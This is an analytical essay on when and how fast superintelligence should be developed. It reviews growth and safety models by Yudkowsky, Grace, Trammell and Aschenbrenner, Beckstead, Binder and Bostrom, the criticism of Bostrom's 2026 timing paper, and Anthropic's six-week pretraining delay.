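Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, argued in 2013 that slower growth would improve humanity's chances. He thought that safe AI would require a long series of insights, each building on the last, while many people working side by side could make progress on unsafe AI. Unsafe AI would also benefit more from computing power. A richer world would have more researchers and computers, so it would speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI. He thought trying to slow the world economy would be a poor use of effort and did not recommend it.

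Katja Grace replied that he had the direction of the effect wrong. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a working life. One researcher can then complete a line of thought that would otherwise have passed between several people, each of whom had to learn the subject from scratch. This kind of growth makes research less parallel and so helps work that has to be done in sequence.

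Yudkowsky and Grace disagree largely because growth can mean more researchers or more productive ones. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if the extra money mainly hires people and buys hardware, and Grace's if it makes each person faster, as cognitive enhancement and Bostrom's accelerator would. AI assistance both adds workers and speeds up each one. Cotra's comparison with a time warp puts AI assistance nearer to Grace's case, but running many copies of a model at once also makes parallel work easier, so the exchange doesn't settle which side gains.

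Long before he called for a pause, Christiano thought general progress mattered less than either argument suggests. Technology and wealth will presumably approach some limit eventually, so faster growth today mostly brings forward a condition humanity would reach anyway. On this view, changing what kind of progress people make is usually more important than changing its overall speed. This is a good reason not to treat growth policy as a major tool against existential risk, but it leaves open whether the small effect of faster growth is good or bad.

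### Will richer societies buy more safety?

The most developed case for growth relies on people's willingness to pay for safety. Aschenbrenner built the first version alone in a 2019 draft. In his model, risk rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety, such as pollution control, laboratory protection and safer nuclear weapons. As people get richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes more valuable, so they move workers and scientists into safety. Risk can rise at first and later fall, in an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the early years more dangerous but gets humanity to the safe period sooner.

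The later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner is simpler. A is again the level of technology, but x is now the fraction of feasible consumption that society allows itself, so actual consumption is Ax. The annual risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β larger than both α and 1.

Suppose α = 1, β = 2, and society begins by consuming all it can (x = 1). If technology quadruples and policy stays the same, annual risk quadruples. If people instead give up 60% of what they could now consume, x falls to 0.4 and annual risk becomes 4 × 0.4², or 64% of its original level. They still consume 1.6 times as much as they did before the advance. Better technology therefore lets people be both richer and safer, although every advance raises risk if policy doesn't respond.

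Acceleration then lowers total risk in two ways besides shortening the time spent at each level of technology. It brings forward wealthier periods, which tend to be safer, and people who expect faster growth spend more on safety now because they have a more valuable future to protect. These effects don't depend on special concern for distant generations, since even a planner who discounts the future heavily will want more safety as consumption rises.

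The result depends on several assumptions. Extra consumption must lose its value quickly enough as people get richer, or they won't give up enough of it for safety. In Aschenbrenner's draft, a catastrophe can be impossible to avert if risk grows too strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish too fast. Growth can also be too fast if speed itself adds danger, as in the step-risk model with ζ above 1. In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

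David Thorstad raised a different objection to an early draft, which treats consumption as the source of danger. He argued that most people who worry about existential risk worry about particular technologies (Harris 2023, *Summary*). In the newer model, technology raises risk directly, though the remedy is still to give up consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this model avoids the criticism.

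A more serious problem is that the model has a single planner. In a forum discussion of the draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. If countries fail to coordinate, they may use their wealth to buy better weapons. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that the safety response may never come if developers lock in an AI system's values before anyone realizes that growth is raising the risk.

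For superintelligence, the response may also come too late. The wealth effect works through people's incomes, and the model's planner adjusts policy as soon as a change is worthwhile. If AI research doubles its speed within a year, the dangerous step could come before most people are noticeably richer and before any legislature has acted. The model is more persuasive about growth over several generations than about a sudden acceleration in one industry.

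### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider such an acceleration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could plausibly produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War would last about seven months. Decision-makers would have 31 hours instead of 13 days to handle the Cuban Missile Crisis, and they would still need to sleep during that time.

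This shows the effect of setting Bostrom's accelerator to fast when the outcome of events depended on how long people had to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many challenges to arrive together, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorship and the question of what rights digital minds should have. Solving the control problem would not settle all of these. Some resemble Bostrom's weapon more than his control problem, because they need treaties, laws and habits that have always taken people years to work out.

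One response is to leave the hard questions to superintelligent advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, but think that others will become urgent before such advisers exist, or that whoever holds power by then may not want the advice. They therefore recommend starting early on institutions that take a long time to build, and speeding up the development of AI tools that help people forecast, negotiate and make decisions. A tool that let diplomats reach an agreement in a month instead of a year would speed up some of the learning that Bostrom's accelerator leaves at its ordinary pace.

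## Models of when to build superintelligence

Most later work on timing considers changing only the date of superintelligence, whereas Bostrom's accelerator changes the pace of overall development. If only the date moves, there is an argument for haste that his accelerator rules out, because superintelligence can arrive before other dangerous technologies. But delay also becomes more useful, because safety researchers keep working at full speed during the delay.

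### AI risk against all other risks

Nick Beckstead built an early model of this kind in 2015, in *Differential technological development*, a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His inputs came from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that a safe advanced AI would make those risks negligible as soon as it arrived.

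Bringing AI forward then reduces other risk by 14/85 of a percentage point, or about 0.16 points, for each year gained. A relative increase of about 3.3% in the risk from AI, from 5% to 5.16%, would cancel that gain.

Beckstead found no simple way to model how much losing a year of preparation would increase the risk from AI, but he gave an example. If 20 more years of research would halve the risk, each year lowers it by 0.125 percentage points on average. That is less than 0.16, so faster AI makes humanity safer. But if researchers could halve the risk in 15 years, each year would lower it by about 0.167 points, and faster AI would make humanity less safe. Nobody can estimate the pace of safety research precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

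The survey figures are now mainly of historical interest, and Beckstead had little confidence in them even then. He guessed that the participants were unusually worried about such risks. His model depends most on the ratio of AI risk to all other risk. If AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, a rise of only 0.12% in AI risk cancels the benefit of a year's speed-up. One commenter, Brian Tomasik, thought the ratio was close to ten and concluded from the model that AI should not be sped up.

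The Ord figures in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (10% for AI and about 8% for other step risks) make a much weaker case for speeding up. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, Beckstead's method implies that speeding up by a year is worthwhile only if it raises AI risk by less than about 0.8% in relative terms, from 10% to about 10.08%.

Beckstead listed eight limitations. The most serious is probably the assumption that other risks are spread evenly over time, because it ignores the order in which technologies arrive. If advanced AI is due in 2050 and nanotechnology in 2060, AI already comes first, so getting it even sooner does not reduce the risk from nanotechnology. AI might also leave some dangers in place, such as nuclear weapons. The 5% estimate presumably assumes some arrival date and some amount of preparation. The date could also affect which country gets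 advanced AI first, and whether it does so in a calm or tense period.

### When does waiting stop being worthwhile?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions a 2021 model by Binder that gives a general rule for weighing state risk, or background hazard, against the step risk of superintelligence.

Let h be the annual background hazard, and let p(t) be the chance that the transition to superintelligence goes well if it happens at time t. Humanity survives until t with probability e^(−ht), so the chance that it survives until then and the transition goes well is p(t) × e^(−ht). Waiting longer increases p(t) but decreases e^(−ht). The product keeps rising, and humanity should keep waiting, as long as p′(t)/p(t), the proportional growth rate of p, is greater than h.

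Suppose AI risk is 10%, safety research reduces it by 2% of its current level each year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. In the first year, AI risk falls to 9.8%, so the chance of a safe transition rises from 90% to 90.2%, a proportional gain of about 0.22%. This is more than the 0.1% hazard, so it is better to wait. The yearly gain shrinks as AI risk falls, and it equals the hazard after about 37 years, when AI risk is about 4.8%. If the background hazard were 0.3% a year, even the first year's gain would be too small, and it would be best to launch immediately.

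In the 37-year case, waiting raises humanity's overall chance from 90% to about 91.8%. A wait of 20 years already raises it to 91.4%, so missing the ideal date by a decade or two lowers the chance only slightly here, as long as the numbers are roughly right.

But the ideal date depends heavily on the hazard. If Ord's whole estimate for engineered pandemics counts as state risk, the hazard is 0.037% a year and the wait grows to about 85 years. If the hazard is instead Beckstead's 14 percentage points spread over 85 years, the wait shrinks to about 14 years. All of these figures also assume safety research keeps cutting the risk by 2% a year for decades, which is a guess.

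A government that sees a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a war faces a much higher hazard than humanity does. Under this rule, with the same rate of safety progress, it would do best for itself by launching as soon as AI risk fell to about 33%. A new safety method that cut the risk from 40% to 30% could therefore backfire by persuading that government to launch decades before humanity as a whole should want it to.

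### The case for speed for people alive now

The person-affecting perspective has a much larger background hazard because it counts ordinary deaths. In *Superintelligence* (pp. 245–246), Bostrom argues that this perspective favours speed, because by default almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century, and a superintelligence that went well could probably extend the lives of everyone still alive.

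Katja Grace added in *Superintelligence 27* that people have more to lose from a catastrophe once they have a reasonable chance of living much longer by some other route. At that point, even someone who cares only about existing people should become careful again.

Bostrom turned the argument into a series of models in 2026. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, their annual risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

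A critic on the forum LessWrong took this figure as the level of risk the model accepts. Bostrom replied that it is only the level of risk below which launching superintelligence raises life expectancy. The model compares launching now with never launching, and it gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the next one. The figure also depends on a huge gain in lifespan. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would drop to 33%.

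The next model lets the decision-maker wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the delays that maximize life expectancy:

| Reduction in AI risk per year | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

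Very slow safety progress often favours launching at once, because people would die during a wait that reduced the risk very little. Very fast progress favours a short wait, because researchers soon finish most of the safety work. Intermediate rates favour long delays when the initial risk is high.

Bostrom's calculation is almost the same as Binder's, but it uses an individual's chance of dying instead of humanity's chance of extinction. Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, or 1 in 40. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a delay of eight months. With an annual extinction hazard of 0.1% and everything else the same, Binder's rule gives a delay of about 29 years. The choice between the individual's perspective and humanity's affects the result far more than most of the technical assumptions do.

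The 2.5% figure is questionable. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the first few years, which are the years that matter for a short delay. With 0.75% in his formula, the eight months become about 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the true answer is probably much closer to a decade than to eight months.

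Other reasonable changes to the assumptions also change the results a lot. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. Bostrom advises against fixating on the specific numbers.

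### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A more robust part of Bostrom's paper concerns when to pause. He divides the time before full deployment into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build a superintelligent system, so safety researchers have to work with theory and weaker systems. Phase 2 lasts from when the system exists until its developers fully deploy it.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then test the real system and use its abilities in their work. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, after which returns diminish. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause for a few months to a few years once the system exists, and in some of these it is also worth speeding up Phase 1 to reach the period of fast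 safety progress sooner.

If a month of safety work achieves more once the system exists, a late pause is valuable whether or not one counts future generations. But the main reason to hurry through Phase 1 is that people are dying in the meantime. Those deaths add little to existential risk, so the case for hurrying is much weaker from the impersonal perspective. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for future work, so the paper doesn't answer the question he designed the accelerator for.

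In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers run safety tests as they work. Launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing makes more sense here than setting a fixed launch date. The policy only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. It could push the work into secret military programmes. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. A strict enforcement system could become oppressive, or turn a temporary halt into a permanent one. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends automatically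 when a competitor catches up.

### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström expresses dismay at the paper. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom put forward a reckless conclusion and then say he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

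Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong, where he had posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. He also thought the surgery analogy ignored the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He conceded people might well quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration.

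Bostrom's answer about extinction is less satisfying. He said that the preference for humanity to continue belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. But as the commenter habryka pointed out, existing people care about the future of humanity, so even a view that counts only existing people should take that preference into account. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but a government can care much less about future people than about present ones and still regard extinction as a disaster.

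Even modest concern for the future changes the results. Another commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect 1,008 more years of life, down from 1,120.

The same commenter compared the 97% gamble with a policy of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases, and most people would find the policy monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the policy would also leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Those are fair reasons to reject the policy, but they don't make the gamble look any better, because if it fails, nobody is left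 to have descendants.

A commenter also raised Grace's earlier point about other routes to a long life. Bostrom accepts in his paper that effective anti-ageing medicine could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but the commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such medicine is. Bostrom replied that progress had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late. This is reasonable, but without an estimate it is hard to know how much to rely on the 40-year baseline.

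### Anthropic's six-week delay

Developers now have some experience of slowing down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give it time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

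A day later, the AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because research at Anthropic would continue during the delay, so the training run could start late but use better methods.

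Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Lifland predicts that if the company kept this up throughout the takeoff, it would push back major milestones by about two to four weeks, more than the training delay would. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that a slower pace might gain "an extra year or two", far more than these measures would.

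However, calendar time is a poor measure of what Anthropic gained. If six weeks of work makes the weights much harder to steal, or fixes a flaw in how the company trains its models, the delay could be worthwhile even if it moves the arrival of superintelligence by only three days. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit.

Bostrom's accelerator would slow every developer at once, along with biotechnology, politics and culture, whereas Anthropic's delay slows part of the work at one company. Its rivals can keep going, and if Anthropic waits longer than its lead, another developer will decide how carefully to take the next step. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and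 undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Even a worldwide agreement to delay superintelligence would differ from using Bostrom's lever to slow overall development, because other dangerous technologies would still arrive on their old schedule and safety research could continue at its old speed.
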